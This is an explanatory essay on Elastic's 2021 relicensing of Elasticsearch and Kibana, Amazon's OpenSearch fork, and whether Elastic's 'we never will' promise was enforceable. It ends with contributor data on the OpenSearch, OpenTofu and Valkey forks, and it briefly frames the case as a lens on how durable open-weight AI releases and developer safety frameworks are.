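# Elastic's 2021 licence change, the Amazon fork, and how durable open-weight releases and AI safety commitments are

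## What Elastic promised and what it changed in 2021

Elastic develops Elasticsearch, a search engine that organisations run over their own data, and Kibana, a companion program that turns the results into charts and dashboards. On 14 January 2021 it announced that it would move new versions from Apache 2.0, a permissive open source licence, to a choice of two more restrictive licences. Less than three years earlier it had stated in writing that it would never make this change. Amazon, which was selling Elasticsearch as a cloud service, announced the following week that it would fork the last open version, starting a separate project from a copy of the code. Elastic partly reversed the change in 2024 by adding an open source licence, the AGPL, as a third option, as Willison explained in *Elasticsearch is open source again*.

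The episode is a test of how far people can rely on a public commitment when the company that made it can rewrite its own terms. The same question applies to AI developers, some of which release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which together with its architecture determine what it does. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its licence, data and training code are open. The licence can even be the one Elastic gave up, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0*, whose text is on Google's site for its Gemma models. Many developers also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which link dangerous capabilities in their models to required protections. A developer writes its own framework and can revise it, much as Elastic could revise what it had said about licensing.

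How far a dispute about a search engine helps in judging either offer depends on exactly what Elastic promised and what it then changed.

### The software and the two businesses that sold it

Shay Banon began writing Elasticsearch in 2009, released it as open source in 2010 and co-founded Elastic in 2012. He built it on Apache Lucene, an older open source search library. Elasticsearch stores data as documents, spreads them over a cluster of machines and does not need a fixed schema in advance, according to AWS's *New – Amazon Elasticsearch Service*. Companies use it to search server logs, monitor applications and analyse website clicks.

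In Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Banon described how the company meant to earn money from free software. He rejected selling support alone, because a company that earns its money from support has no motive to make its product easier to use. He also rejected a separate "enterprise edition", which he thought would divide paying customers from everyone else. Elastic chose a model called open core, in which the central program is open source and the company keeps the rights to a set of extensions, some free and some sold by subscription. Elastic's extensions, called X-Pack, included security, alerting and machine learning. The company also sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service. In the quarter that ended in October 2020, Elastic had more than 12,900 subscription customers, and subscriptions made up 93% of its revenue.

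Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), entered the same market on 1 October 2015 with Amazon Elasticsearch Service. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Elasticsearch Service* (2015), a customer could set up a cluster in minutes, and AWS supplied the machines, installed the software and replaced any machine that failed. Customers paid Amazon, which owed Elastic nothing for the code under the Apache 2.0 licence.

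### What each licence permits

An open source licence, as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) defines it, lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose. A source-available licence lets people read the code and often use it free of charge, but restricts some uses, usually competing ones. Elastic moved from open source to source-available licensing in 2021 while continuing to call its products "free and open".

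Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), each contributor grants every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Recipients may combine the code with closed software and sell the result. If they pass the code on, they must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Section 6 gives them no permission to use the owner's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. The licence therefore gave Amazon a clear right to use Elasticsearch's code but no comparable right to use its name.

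MongoDB, a database company, wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL) in 2018 to deal with cloud vendors who, in its view, captured the value of open source projects and contributed nothing. The licence follows the GPL, an older licence under which anyone who distributes a changed version must share the source on the same terms. MongoDB added section 13, which its *Server Side Public License FAQ* quotes in full. Under that section, anyone who offers the program to others as a service must publish the source code of all the programs used to provide that service, including management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software, under the SSPL and at no charge. When Elastic adopted the licence, it summarised this duty as releasing one's modifications and "the source code of your management layers", which is much narrower than MongoDB's list.

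Lawyers and programmers disagreed over whether any cloud host could comply. The commenter mjg59 argued on the Linux news site LWN that Amazon would have to hand over the code of its storage and domain-name services, and would also have to relicense Linux, which it does not own. He concluded that MongoDB had deliberately made the condition impossible to meet so that hosts would pay for a proprietary licence instead. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, posting as kemitchell (2021) in *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary*, answered that such readings stretched the text to make it fail, and that a host willing to share everything should be able to comply. But he agreed that section 13 was poorly written, and he suspected that its main purpose was defence against Amazon. No cloud host could have relied on a clause that even its defender found unclear, so the SSPL option had little practical value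 for a company like Amazon.

Elastic's other option was its own Elastic License. According to Elastic's *License Change Clarification*, the version in force in January 2021 allowed free use but prohibited selling the product as a service, redistributing it, unlocking paid features and running modified copies in production. In the same post, Elastic raised the possibility of letting the restrictions lapse after a fixed period, typically three or four years, when the code would automatically convert to Apache 2.0. But it worried that Amazon would abuse such a clause. Version 2 of the licence, issued in time for release 7.11, had no conversion date, and its new copyright grant omitted the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

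Version 2 was more permissive in other respects. It allows users to modify and redistribute the software, but not to offer it as a managed service, tamper with licence keys or remove legal notices. Elastic illustrated the managed-service limit with a website for cat pictures. The site may use Elasticsearch for its search box and show its customers read-only Kibana dashboards, but a firm may not give customers direct access to most of Elasticsearch's functions.

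| Licence | Someone using it in-house | A business building a product on it | A cloud host selling it as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | May run and change it freely | May include it in open or closed products, keeping the notices | May sell it and publish nothing, but gets no right to the name |
| SSPL | May run and change it freely | May build on it, but must share modified versions it distributes under the SSPL | Must publish the code of the whole service under the SSPL |
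| Elastic License, version 1 | May run it free, but not modified copies in production | May build applications on it, but not redistribute it | May not sell it |
| Elastic License, version 2 | May run and change it, leaving paid features locked | May include and redistribute it within the three limits | May not sell it |

### The promise

On 27 February 2018 Banon told Elastic's annual conference that the company would open the code of X-Pack. Anyone would be able to read it and suggest changes, but its licence would not be open source. Elastic would keep the X-Pack code in the same public repositories as the Apache-licensed code, in its own folder, and include it in the standard download. A separate download would contain only the Apache-licensed code.

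Users had reason to wonder where this was leading. In the accompanying post, Banon wrote, "We will remain an open source company," and added that he and his team were personally committed to it. He also wrote that all existing Apache 2.0 code would keep the same licence. When a user asked on Elastic's forum why the company was mixing two kinds of code in one place, the reply repeated that nothing would change for the Apache code (*Doubling Down on Open - Why not two separate repos?*, 2018).

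Elastic used its firmest wording that April on a page called "We Opened X-Pack", where it wrote that it had not changed the licence of any of the Apache code of Elasticsearch, Kibana, Beats and Logstash, "and we never will". The quotation comes from AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, and AWS was a party to the dispute, but there is some independent support for it. InfoQ's *Elastic Changes Licences for Elasticsearch and Kibana* reported that Peter Zaitsev, co-founder of the database company Percona, also recalled Elastic promising "never" to change the core licence. The February post makes the same commitment without the word "never".

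When Elastic promised to remain an open source company, it was fairly clearly using the OSI's definition of "open source". Elastic explained in its X-Pack FAQ that the X-Pack code would not be open source, because no OSI-approved licence would cover it. A forum user copied that part of the FAQ into the thread *"Doubling down on open" question* (2018).

In March 2019 AWS, in partnership with Expedia Group and Netflix, launched Open Distro for Elasticsearch, a free package that combined Elastic's Apache-licensed code with new features. The AWS executive Adrian Cockcroft explained why in AWS's *Keeping Open Source Open*. He wrote that since June 2018 Elastic had mixed so much proprietary code into the project that developers could not tell which parts were open and might break a licence by accident. He argued that maintainers had a duty to keep the open version open and to avoid "changing the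 rules midstream", and said that Amazon did not intend to fork Elasticsearch. The package was also a commercial threat to Elastic, though Cockcroft did not dwell on this. Its new features, all under Apache 2.0, included security, alerting and SQL queries, which overlapped with what Elastic offered in X-Pack.

Banon replied in Elastic's *On "Open" Distros, Open Source, and Building a Company*. He accused Amazon of splintering the community and wrote that the new package contained code copied from Elastic's commercial products. Cockcroft wrote that in earlier talks Elastic had turned down Amazon's offer of significant resources for a version free of proprietary code. Banon wrote that Amazon had wanted preferential treatment and that Elastic had told it to submit its changes like everybody else. He also wrote, less than two years before Elastic changed its licence, that the company had kept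 its open source code "under the same license" and stood by its word.

Elastic also sued Amazon in 2019 for trademark infringement over the name Amazon Elasticsearch Service. The case was still open when Elastic changed its licence, and the companies settled it in February 2022.

### The announcement of January 2021

Banon announced the change in a post titled *Doubling down on open, Part II*. From release 7.11, the Apache-licensed source code of Elasticsearch and Kibana would move to a dual licence, with users choosing either the SSPL or the Elastic License. The finished downloads would come only under the Elastic License, as the standard ones had since 2018.

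He presented this as a small step. More than 90% of new downloads were already of the standard version, so he argued that nothing would change for most users. Amazon had used much the same fact in 2019 to argue that Elastic was steering users away from the open version. The figure is weak evidence of what users wanted, because the standard version was the default.

Banon recalled in the post that Elastic had opened X-Pack in 2018, but he did not mention what it had promised at the same time. The post ends with a legal notice, common among listed companies, in which Elastic warns that its "forward-looking statements" may not come true, including those about "the licensing of the company's code". The 2018 post has no such notice. Elastic was still a private company then and went public eight months later.

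The "We Opened X-Pack" page remained online with its promise in place. According to AWS, Elastic added a footnote saying that "circumstances have changed".

Elastic kept some of its 2018 promises better than others. It had said that existing Apache code would keep its licence, and this remained true for versions already released, which Amazon's fork depended on. The "never" promise on the X-Pack page covered four products, but less than three years later Elastic changed the licence for Elasticsearch and Kibana, the two at the centre of its business. Elastic had also said it would remain an open source company. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the SSPL "is not considered open source" and described its own licence as source-available, so its main products were no longer open source by the definition it had used in 2018.

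### The reasons each side gave

Elastic's main complaint was that some cloud providers sold open source products as a service "without contributing back", which diverted money that would otherwise have funded development. A few days later, in Elastic's *Amazon: NOT OK*, Banon listed further grievances against Amazon. He wrote that Amazon had used the Elasticsearch name without permission, that its chief technology officer had falsely tweeted in 2015 that the service was a collaboration with Elastic, and that customers had been confused ever since. Elastic also believed that a third party had copied its commercial code into Open Distro, and Banon said Amazon had recently been taking "inspiration" from the design of Elastic's proprietary features. Microsoft, Google and Alibaba had all reached working arrangements with Elastic, he wrote, so the problem was Amazon's conduct, not hosting itself.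 He concluded that "AWS's behavior has forced us to take this step."

AWS rejected that last point. "We didn't make them do anything," its managers wrote. They said Elastic wanted to stop others from selling managed Elasticsearch so that it could build a bigger business. Elastic had every right to change its licence, they said, but should "own their own decision". AWS answered the charge that it didn't contribute by listing nine sets of changes it had submitted to Elasticsearch and citing more than 230 contributions to Lucene in 2020 alone. Elastic's charge was therefore wrong if taken literally. It is easier to defend as a claim that AWS contributed relatively little, because nine submissions over nearly two years are few compared with the output of a company with hundreds of engineers, though the work on Lucene also benefited Elastic.

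Elastic's complaint about the name is harder to connect with its decision to change the licence. Apache 2.0 had never given Amazon rights to the trademark, and a new copyright licence did not strengthen Elastic's claim to it. Banon told VentureBeat, in *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch*, that the lawsuit was dragging and that changing the licence was a faster way to help customers tell the two products apart. In the same interview he said that Amazon had been "totally entitled" to offer the service under Apache 2.0. The new terms directly ended that entitlement for future versions, which is close to the motive that AWS had alleged.

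The footnote's explanation is also open to doubt. Amazon had been selling its service for more than two years when Elastic made its promise, and the chief technology officer's tweet dated from the service's launch. Banon said in 2021 that Elastic had chosen a proprietary licence for its free features in 2018 partly to keep them from companies such as Amazon. Elastic therefore already knew about the circumstance that mattered most. New developments included Open Distro, the slow lawsuit, the growth of Amazon's service, and MongoDB's example of a licence written against cloud hosts, but Elastic had not made its promise conditional on any of these. It had not said what would release it from the promise or how it would go about changing its mind. Amazon also went back on an earlier statement when it forked the software, but it had said only that it did not intend to.

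By its own measures, the reversal did Elastic little harm. Banon told VentureBeat about a year later that downloads and community activity were steady or rising, and the company's revenue had continued to grow. Elastic had the most reason to report those figures, and they leave out people who had relied on the promise without being customers. Zaitsev thought the promise had mattered to many outside programmers when they decided to contribute. Some of the anger in January 2021 was on their behalf. The Open Source Initiative's board complained in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* that volunteers had given their work to a public commons and now found it inside a proprietary product. The board also called it deception to present such software as open source. Mitchell, writing under his own name this time, thought the board's criticism was misdirected and replied in *Righteous, Expedient,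 Wrong* (2021).

Yet the OSI's board accepted, as AWS did, that Elastic was free to choose another licence if its business needed one. The programmer Drew DeVault was more critical in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic* (2021). He pointed out that Elasticsearch's 1,573 contributors still owned the copyright in what they had written, but had also given Elastic a licence to distribute their work without restriction. He called this a loophole and believed that Elastic had put it there from the start with a change like this one in mind.

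## What Elastic could change and what it could not take back

By January 2021, people could point to three things as Elastic's commitment to open source. Elastic had released the core code of Elasticsearch and Kibana under Apache 2.0, up to and including version 7.10. It had chosen the same licence for each new version, and it had promised in writing to keep doing so. These three things had very different legal force. The licence on released copies was a grant of rights, and it survived the change. Elastic chose the licence for each new version separately, and from 7.11 it chose differently. The promise concerned those future choices, and nobody made Elastic keep it.

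Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"* that people tend to call any change of terms "relicensing", which hides these differences. Elastic, MongoDB and HashiCorp all put new terms on new work only. An owner can also relicense old versions, but this just gives users an extra option. When projects under version 2 of the GPL adopted version 3, for example, people with old releases could follow either. An owner would have to revoke the old terms to remove that choice, and Mitchell wrote that companies had so far found other ways to deal with rivals. He also noted that no common open source licence contains a promise to keep working on a project, let alone to do so under particular terms.

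### Rights in the copies already released

Section 2 of the Apache Software Foundation's licence makes the copyright grant both perpetual and irrevocable. Irrevocability matters more. By default, Mitchell explains, whoever grants a licence can take it back at any time, so a licence with no end date could still be withdrawn. A grant made under a contract is harder to withdraw. Mitchell and the colleagues he has consulted think that even the MIT licence, which doesn't mention revocation, is probably close to impossible to revoke. This is partly because copies of popular software are scattered across the web, and the people who hold them can reasonably rely on the licence text that came with them. He does wonder whether this protection weakens as more people download software from a few central sites.

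An irrevocable grant can still have conditions. A company that strips out the required notices breaches Apache 2.0, and under section 3 anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses their patent licence for it. But Elastic could not add conditions to version 7.10 after releasing it.

Section 4 of the Apache licence allowed Elastic to make its 2021 change. Anyone who modifies Apache-licensed code may put "additional or different license terms" on the changes, or on the new version as a whole, as long as they still meet the original conditions. Version 7.11 combined old code with new, and according to Mitchell, the new terms mattered because they covered what had changed since 7.10. Anyone content with the old code could still take it from 7.10 under the old terms.

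Elastic kept the Elasticsearch name under section 6 of the Apache License, so users looking for the next version would find Elastic's release, under its new licence terms.

### A company running version 7.10.2

When Elastic released 7.11 in February 2021, a company might have been running 7.10.2, the last version with an Apache-licensed edition. Its rights depended on which download it had installed, because Apache 2.0 covered only part of the 7.10 source code, as a reply to the user truth_is on Elastic's forum confirmed. The table is for a company that had installed the Apache-only download and would upgrade under version 2 of the Elastic License, whose limits Elastic set out in its FAQ.

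| | Staying on 7.10.2 | Upgrading to 7.11 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Running it in production | Allowed indefinitely | Allowed, free of charge |
| Changing it and passing it on | Allowed, keeping the notices | Allowed, within the licence's three limits |
| Selling it as a managed service | Allowed | Forbidden |
| New features from Elastic | None | Yes |
| Security fixes from Elastic | None | Yes, while Elastic maintains the series |

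Many users found the new terms easy to accept. Security Onion (2021), which packages free security monitoring tools, told its users that they could keep using Elastic's basic features at no cost. It planned to move its current edition to Elastic 7.11 and leave its older edition on 7.10.2, because it was retiring the older one in April 2021.

A company that could not accept the new terms had a growing security problem. A reply in the forum thread *Security vulnerability support in ES 6.8.8* explained that Elastic never updates a version it has released. Under its published maintenance policy, Elastic puts fixes in either the next minor version or a patch for the latest one. So after February 2021, every fix for the 7.x series came with the new licence.

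Later that year Elastic disclosed a flaw in the Grok parser, one of Elasticsearch's text-processing components, that let a user who could submit arbitrary queries crash a server. Elastic scored the flaw at 5.7 on the standard ten-point severity scale. It released the fix in 7.13.3 for the 7.x series and in 6.8.17 for an older series. According to the same forum thread, the licence change applied only from 7.11 onwards, so a company on the older series could apparently take the fix under the old terms, while a company on 7.10.2 could not. The Linux distribution Arch packaged 7.10.2, and its *CVE-2021-22144 log* lists that package as affected, with no fixed version.

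Elastic published the source code of its fixes, but a company that copied one into 7.10.2 would have accepted the new terms for that code. The company could instead write its own fix at its own expense. Search Guard (2021), which sells security software for Elasticsearch, advertised long-term support for 7.10.2 and told users they could keep running it safely. But the offer, as worded, was to backport critical fixes to Search Guard's own product, and those fixes would not repair a flaw in Elasticsearch itself.

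Even a safe old version can become hard to keep. In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a logging library inside Elasticsearch and many other programs. According to Elastic's *Apache Log4j2 Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2021), attackers could not exploit it in Elasticsearch 7.10.2 on recent versions of Java, and on older ones a single setting prevented information leaks. But Elastic put the updated library only into new releases of the 7.16 and 6.8 series, and it warned that security scanners might keep flagging earlier versions. OpenStack, a cloud software project, still had 7.10.2 in some of its images. Stanley (2022) reported on its mailing list that many enterprises were removing anything they couldn't upgrade to the newest Log4j.

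Elastic had never owed anyone these fixes, because under section 7 of Apache 2.0 users take the software "as is", without a warranty. Users had been relying on Elastic's interest in maintaining its own product, and from 7.11 onwards that interest no longer helped anyone who stayed on an earlier version.

### Whether Elastic needed the contributor agreement

DeVault blamed the change on Elastic's contributor licence agreement (CLA), the contract under which outside programmers gave the company broad rights over their code. Elastic's *Contributor License Agreement (CLA) Guidance* told reviewers not to look at code until they had made sure every contributor had signed. The *Contributor Agreement* page confirmed the terms DeVault had described and added that contributors could not withdraw permission later. Elastic explained that it wanted users to be confident about the code's origins and continuing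 existence, but it offered contributors no limit on the licences it might choose.

DeVault was right about who owned the copyright, but Elastic could probably have made the change without a CLA. IanKelling pointed out on LWN that when the old code is under a permissive licence, a company can write new code under proprietary terms and ship the two together. This is the freedom in section 4, which Elastic had just as Amazon and everyone else did. Another LWN reader thought the Apache licence probably did not allow anyone to change the licence of existing code, but did allow them to mix that code with closed code. Without a CLA, outsiders' code would have stayed under Apache 2.0 inside a product that Elastic sold on its own terms. The law firm Goodwin takes a similar view in *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), saying that this may not be a significant issue for permissive code.

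The CLA was still useful to Elastic. It presumably let the company put outsiders' existing code directly under the SSPL and the Elastic License without tracking which lines still carried Apache's conditions.

Elastic's contributor licence agreement (CLA) would have been decisive if Elasticsearch had been under a copyleft licence, such as the GPL, which requires changed versions to keep the same terms. Without a CLA, a company that wants to put copyleft code under its own terms has to get permission from every copyright holder or remove their code. Jensen and Scacchi, who studied how open source projects change their licences, observed this difficulty in the Linux kernel, which has no CLA and where change becomes harder as more contributors with different aims join. They describe unanimous consent as a general requirement for projects without a CLA, but in practice it applies to copyleft projects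 and not to permissively licensed ones like Elasticsearch. The permissive licence allowed Elastic to release later versions under more restrictive terms, just as it had allowed Amazon to sell the software without paying for it.

### Who could have enforced "we never will"

A contract needs an exchange, but Elastic made its promise to nobody in particular on a public web page and asked for nothing in return. A paying customer might have had a better case. In *Open Source Eventually License Development*, a thread about licences that turn open source after a delay, the lawyer Lawrence Rosen (2013) argued that someone who buys a commercial licence relying on such a promise can enforce it. Eben Moglen (2013), another lawyer, doubted that the buyer could get a court to order the seller to keep the promise once the seller had revoked the original licence. Rosen replied that this would be an ordinary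 contract between two parties.

Elastic's customers would have needed something similar in their own contracts. One version of Elastic's subscription agreement defined "Community Software" as its software under Apache 2.0, "including all updates thereto and new releases thereof". The definition includes future releases, but it does not by itself oblige Elastic to release anything.

Outside contributors did have a contract with Elastic, the CLA, but its published summary did not promise anything about future licences. LWN's *HashiCorp's license change* (2023) reported that HashiCorp's CLA, by contrast, had once described its purpose as keeping the projects under free and open source licences. HashiCorp later removed that sentence, and LWN's readers disagreed about whether people who had signed the earlier version could hold the company to it.

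American courts can also enforce some promises that were never part of a bargain. Under promissory estoppel, a promise is binding if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, those others did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* traces the rule to cases such as that of a church that starts building because parishioners have pledged money.

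A contributor could have made a fairly good case on reliance. Elastic had good reason to expect people to believe its promise, and Zaitsev's account suggests that many contributors did. Injustice would have been harder to show, because the contributor's code was still available under Apache 2.0 and Amazon had promised to maintain it. Elastic could also have argued that its promise covered only code that already existed, whose licence it had never withdrawn.

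Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, had granted a perpetual licence to use some of its game material, and people were making a living under it. According to the law blog Property, intangible, if the company had tried to revoke the licence, those people would have had grounds to sue for breach of contract or under promissory estoppel. Their claim would have been stronger than that of Elastic's users because they would have lost rights they already held, whereas Elastic's users lost the prospect of future versions under the old licence.

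The closest legal scholarship concerns patent pledges, in which companies publicly promise not to enforce certain patents or to license them on fair terms. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), Contreras found that existing contract, property and antitrust theories had fallen short for enforcing these pledges. He proposed that courts presume reliance, as they do in some securities fraud cases, so that anyone in the market could enforce a pledge unless they had knowingly rejected it. In *Patent Pledges* (2015), he limited enforcement to pledges likely to make others rely on them. Maracke and Metzger called the legal status of voluntary pledges ambiguous and almost unpredictable. Elastic's promise would arguably have passed Contreras's test, but his theory was a new proposal and applied to patents.

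Securities law and consumer law offered even less. Securities law protects investors, and Elastic was still private when it made the promise. Elastic also ended its 2021 announcement with a legal notice invoking the statutory "safe harbor" that gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over statements about the future. Consumer law mainly targets deception, and most people who ran Elasticsearch did so for a business. Under either body of law, a claimant would probably have had to show that the promise was misleading when Elastic made it, which is much harder than showing that Elastic later broke it.

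The open source scholar Dirk Riehle faced the same difficulty in *Two types of open source communities*. He assumed that Elastic had the legal right to change the licence, and at first wrote that he had seen no promise not to. When a reader posted the wording of the promise, he accepted that it made Elastic look worse, but asked whether it had been a deliberate lie or an honest belief.

Nobody appears to have sued Elastic over the promise. Amazon could easily have afforded to, and was already fighting Elastic in court over the trademark. But AWS had conceded that Elastic had the right to change its licence, and it had little to gain from a lawsuit because the licence for version 7.10 already gave it the rights it needed.

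### Three conditions for going back on the promise

Elastic was able to withdraw its promise because it had a motive, it alone controlled the official project, and nobody else had the right to enforce the promise. In cases where one of these conditions was missing, the result was different.

Logstash, Elastic's tool for collecting and processing data, was one of the four products named in the promise. Elastic controlled it too, and users had no better legal claim over it. Yet a reply to the forum user YashC (2021) confirmed eight months after the announcement that Logstash was still under Apache 2.0. The most likely reason is that Elastic was competing with Amazon over hosted search and dashboards, and changing Logstash's licence would have done little to help.

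No single party controls the Linux kernel. Its copyright is spread over many holders and its licence is copyleft, so no company could change its licence the way Elastic changed Elasticsearch's. Other companies could have built closed products from Elastic's Apache-licensed code, but only Elastic owned the name and decided what went into the next official release.

Elastic controlled version 7.10 and had a motive to withdraw its licence. It wanted to stop Amazon from selling Elasticsearch, and Amazon was about to build on that version. But everyone who had a copy held an irrevocable licence that they could rely on in court, and Elastic never tried to withdraw it.

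## How the Amazon fork survived and why most licence changes produce none

Anyone with a copy of version 7.10 had the right to keep developing it, but they would have to pay for the work themselves. A search engine needs security fixes, new features and people who understand its code, year after year. Elastic employed dozens of such people. Anyone starting a fork would have to find their own, rename the software and persuade users to move.

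### From the announcement to a working product

Amazon could keep selling old versions of Elasticsearch while it built the replacement. AWS was hosting 18 versions when it announced the fork on 21 January 2021, and the licence change affected none of them. AWS also wrote that it never offered a service based on an open source project without first making sure it could maintain the code itself.

Amazon first had to remove Elastic's branding and the proprietary X-Pack code that sat alongside the open code. AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch* described this as substantial work, and it took until 12 April 2021. That day Amazon published the forked search engine as OpenSearch and the forked Kibana as OpenSearch Dashboards, both under Apache 2.0. The code was in alpha, and AWS warned people not to use it in production.

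Amazon's 2019 package, Open Distro, already contained replacements for much of what Amazon had removed, and Amazon moved these into OpenSearch. The company had therefore built part of the fork two years before Elastic changed the licence.

Amazon also tried to reassure people who had just watched Elastic change its terms. It didn't ask contributors to sign a CLA, and it published permissive rules for using the OpenSearch name. Red Hat, SAP, Capital One and the monitoring company Logz.io announced their support. But Amazon was still the project's "primary steward and maintainer", and even without a CLA it could have put later versions on new terms, as Elastic had.

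OpenSearch 1.0, the first production-ready version, came out in July 2021. According to AWS's *OpenSearch 1.0 launches*, the team had spent the preceding months on testing, build systems and a smooth upgrade path for users of the open version of Elasticsearch. On 8 September, AWS (2021) renamed its cloud service Amazon OpenSearch Service. Customers could run either OpenSearch or Elasticsearch up to version 7.10.

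### The client libraries and the name

Programs usually connect to a search cluster through a client library, a package written for a particular programming language. Elastic maintained the most widely used ones and published them under open source licences. Elastic (2021) announced in a licence update that, from version 7.13, its data-collection tools Beats and Logstash checked whether they were connecting to a genuine Elasticsearch cluster, and that future client libraries would do the same. Elastic said it wanted software to fail early if expected features were missing, rather than misbehave later.

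According to AWS's *Keeping clients of OpenSearch and Elasticsearch compatible with open source*, the checks stopped the updated libraries from connecting to OpenSearch and to the Apache-licensed builds of Elasticsearch 7, including those that Elastic had released. AWS told developers that they could repair a broken application by going back to an earlier version of the library. This suggests that the check caused the failures, rather than the lack of X-Pack features in those builds, which Elastic could have cited as the reason.

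Elastic had not changed the licence of these libraries, so developers kept all their rights under it but still lost something they depended on. The licence also gave them a remedy by letting anyone copy the last versions released before the check was added. Amazon announced that it would fork twelve client projects from those versions.

Amazon did not fork everything. At an OpenSearch (2021) community meeting on 12 July, a member of the team said AWS had no plans to fork Beats and suggested users look at alternatives such as Fluent Bit. Logstash would work with OpenSearch through a plugin. Elastic was also moving two libraries that Kibana used for its interface and charts from Apache 2.0 to its newer licences, and the OpenSearch team was considering absorbing the old versions into Dashboards. Each of these pieces added to the work of leaving Elastic.

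The trademark lawsuit ended in a settlement on 16 February 2022. Elastic (2022) announced that Amazon had begun removing the word Elasticsearch from its website and from the names of its services and projects. Digital Commerce 360's *Elastic settles trademark lawsuit against Amazon's cloud unit* (2022) reported that the companies did not disclose the other terms. Banon later said in a podcast interview, Changelog's *Elasticsearch is open source, again*, that the fork had made the settlement "really easy". Amazon had renamed its main product before the settlement, so it had little left to defend.

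### Why Amazon paid for it, and then gave it away

Amazon could have kept its version private, since Apache 2.0 allows closed products. Carl Meadows, who managed OpenSearch at AWS, told the technology columnist Asay (2022), in *One year of OpenSearch*, that Amazon's paid service had done well because so many people already used the free software and some eventually wanted somebody else to run it. A private version would have cut off that supply of customers. Meadows was therefore content for Oracle, Aiven and Instaclustr to sell competing OpenSearch services.

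Asay thought OpenSearch was making good progress. It had received more than 300 outside contributions, and Adobe had moved its Commerce product from Elasticsearch to OpenSearch. Asay had worked at AWS while the company was setting up the project and was working for MongoDB when he wrote the article, so he had ties to both sides of the wider dispute. He told Meadows that running the project looked like a lot of work, and Meadows agreed. Meadows said customers and partners had to trust that Amazon would not "get bored and go do something else".

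Amazon owned its fork, OpenSearch, for almost three and a half years before transferring it on 16 September 2024 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects for groups of companies. Linux Foundation (2024) named AWS, SAP and Uber as the leading members of a new OpenSearch Software Foundation, with a technical steering committee to oversee the code. The transfer came 18 days after Elastic announced its return to an open source licence.

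### Who wrote the code

Dawn Foster, who researches open source communities, measured how much of this work each company did. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) collected every commit, or recorded change, to the main repositories of three relicensed projects and their forks, then worked out who employed the contributors. Some contributors named their employer on their profile or used a company email address. She searched for the rest by hand, but only if they had made at least ten commits, or five in the smaller projects. She also counted the lines each group added and deleted, because a commit can change one word or thousands of lines.

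Elastic lost almost no regular outside programmers after the licence change because it had hardly any before. In the year before the change, 67 Elastic employees with ten or more commits wrote 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch, and only three outsiders reached ten commits. In the year after, 65 such employees again wrote 96%. In the year to August 2024, the figure was 95%, and only one outsider reached ten commits.

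Amazon therefore had few experienced people to recruit. Foster found nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in its last year under Apache 2.0 and later worked on OpenSearch. Five were Amazon employees. One of them had worked at Elastic until joining Amazon in November 2020, two months before the licence announcement, and another had made a fair number of changes to Elasticsearch for Amazon. Foster thought these two probably gave the fork some continuity.

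In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines. In the year before the project moved to the Linux Foundation, 40 Amazon employees wrote 63%. Six regular contributors from outside Amazon wrote 11%, and one person at Aiven wrote about three-quarters of that.

These figures probably exaggerate how far OpenSearch had spread beyond Amazon. Foster's percentages leave out people with fewer than ten commits, some of whom may also have worked for Amazon. Depending on whether none or all of them did, Amazon's share was between 80% and 93% in the first year and between 63% and 89% in the last, so the true fall could be quite small. The first year's line counts may also include a lot of renaming and reorganisation.

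Even so, seven people is very few compared with Elastic's 65 regular contributors, who added more than five times as many lines in roughly the same period. The comparison overstates Elastic's lead, because its main repository also held its X-Pack code, while OpenSearch kept many features in separate repositories. But Amazon only needed to keep an already mature product safe and useful enough for its customers to stay, which didn't require matching Elastic's output.

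### Two forks with different origins

Different groups started the forks in Foster's other two cases. Terraform is a program that sets up cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Its owner, HashiCorp, moved it from an open source licence to the source-available Business Source License on 10 August 2023. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider. When it didn't, on 25 August a group of companies announced a fork, which became OpenTofu, a Linux Foundation project.

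None of OpenTofu's developers had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the code with even less inside experience than Amazon had. In the first year, 31 people from 11 organisations made at least five commits each. Employees of Spacelift, whose business depended on Terraform, wrote 55% of the added lines, and two similar companies, Env0 and Scalr, wrote another 24%.

Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had many more outside contributors. In its last year under the permissive BSD licence, 12 outsiders from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson made 54% of all commits, while six Redis employees made 28%. Redis's staff wrote far more lines of code, but Foster attributes this to a few very large changes.

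Redis also made a promise much like Elastic's, in a 2018 post stating that the project would always remain under the BSD licence. On 20 March 2024 it replaced that licence with a choice of the SSPL or its own source-available licence. It gave much the same reason as Elastic, that cloud providers were profiting from work Redis had to pay for. Eight days later, several outside contributors launched a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation, with their employers' public support.

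After the licence change, every outsider who had been making regular changes to Redis stopped, and no one from outside the company made five or more commits in the next six months. Valkey had 29 contributors with at least five commits in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. For Valkey's full first year, Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, reported 52 contributors from 13 companies, including 22 people from Redis.

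| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular outside contributors in the year before the change | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Regular outside contributors afterwards | 2 in the first year | 2 in the first year | None in the first six months |
| Time from licence change to fork | About ten weeks | About two weeks | Eight days |
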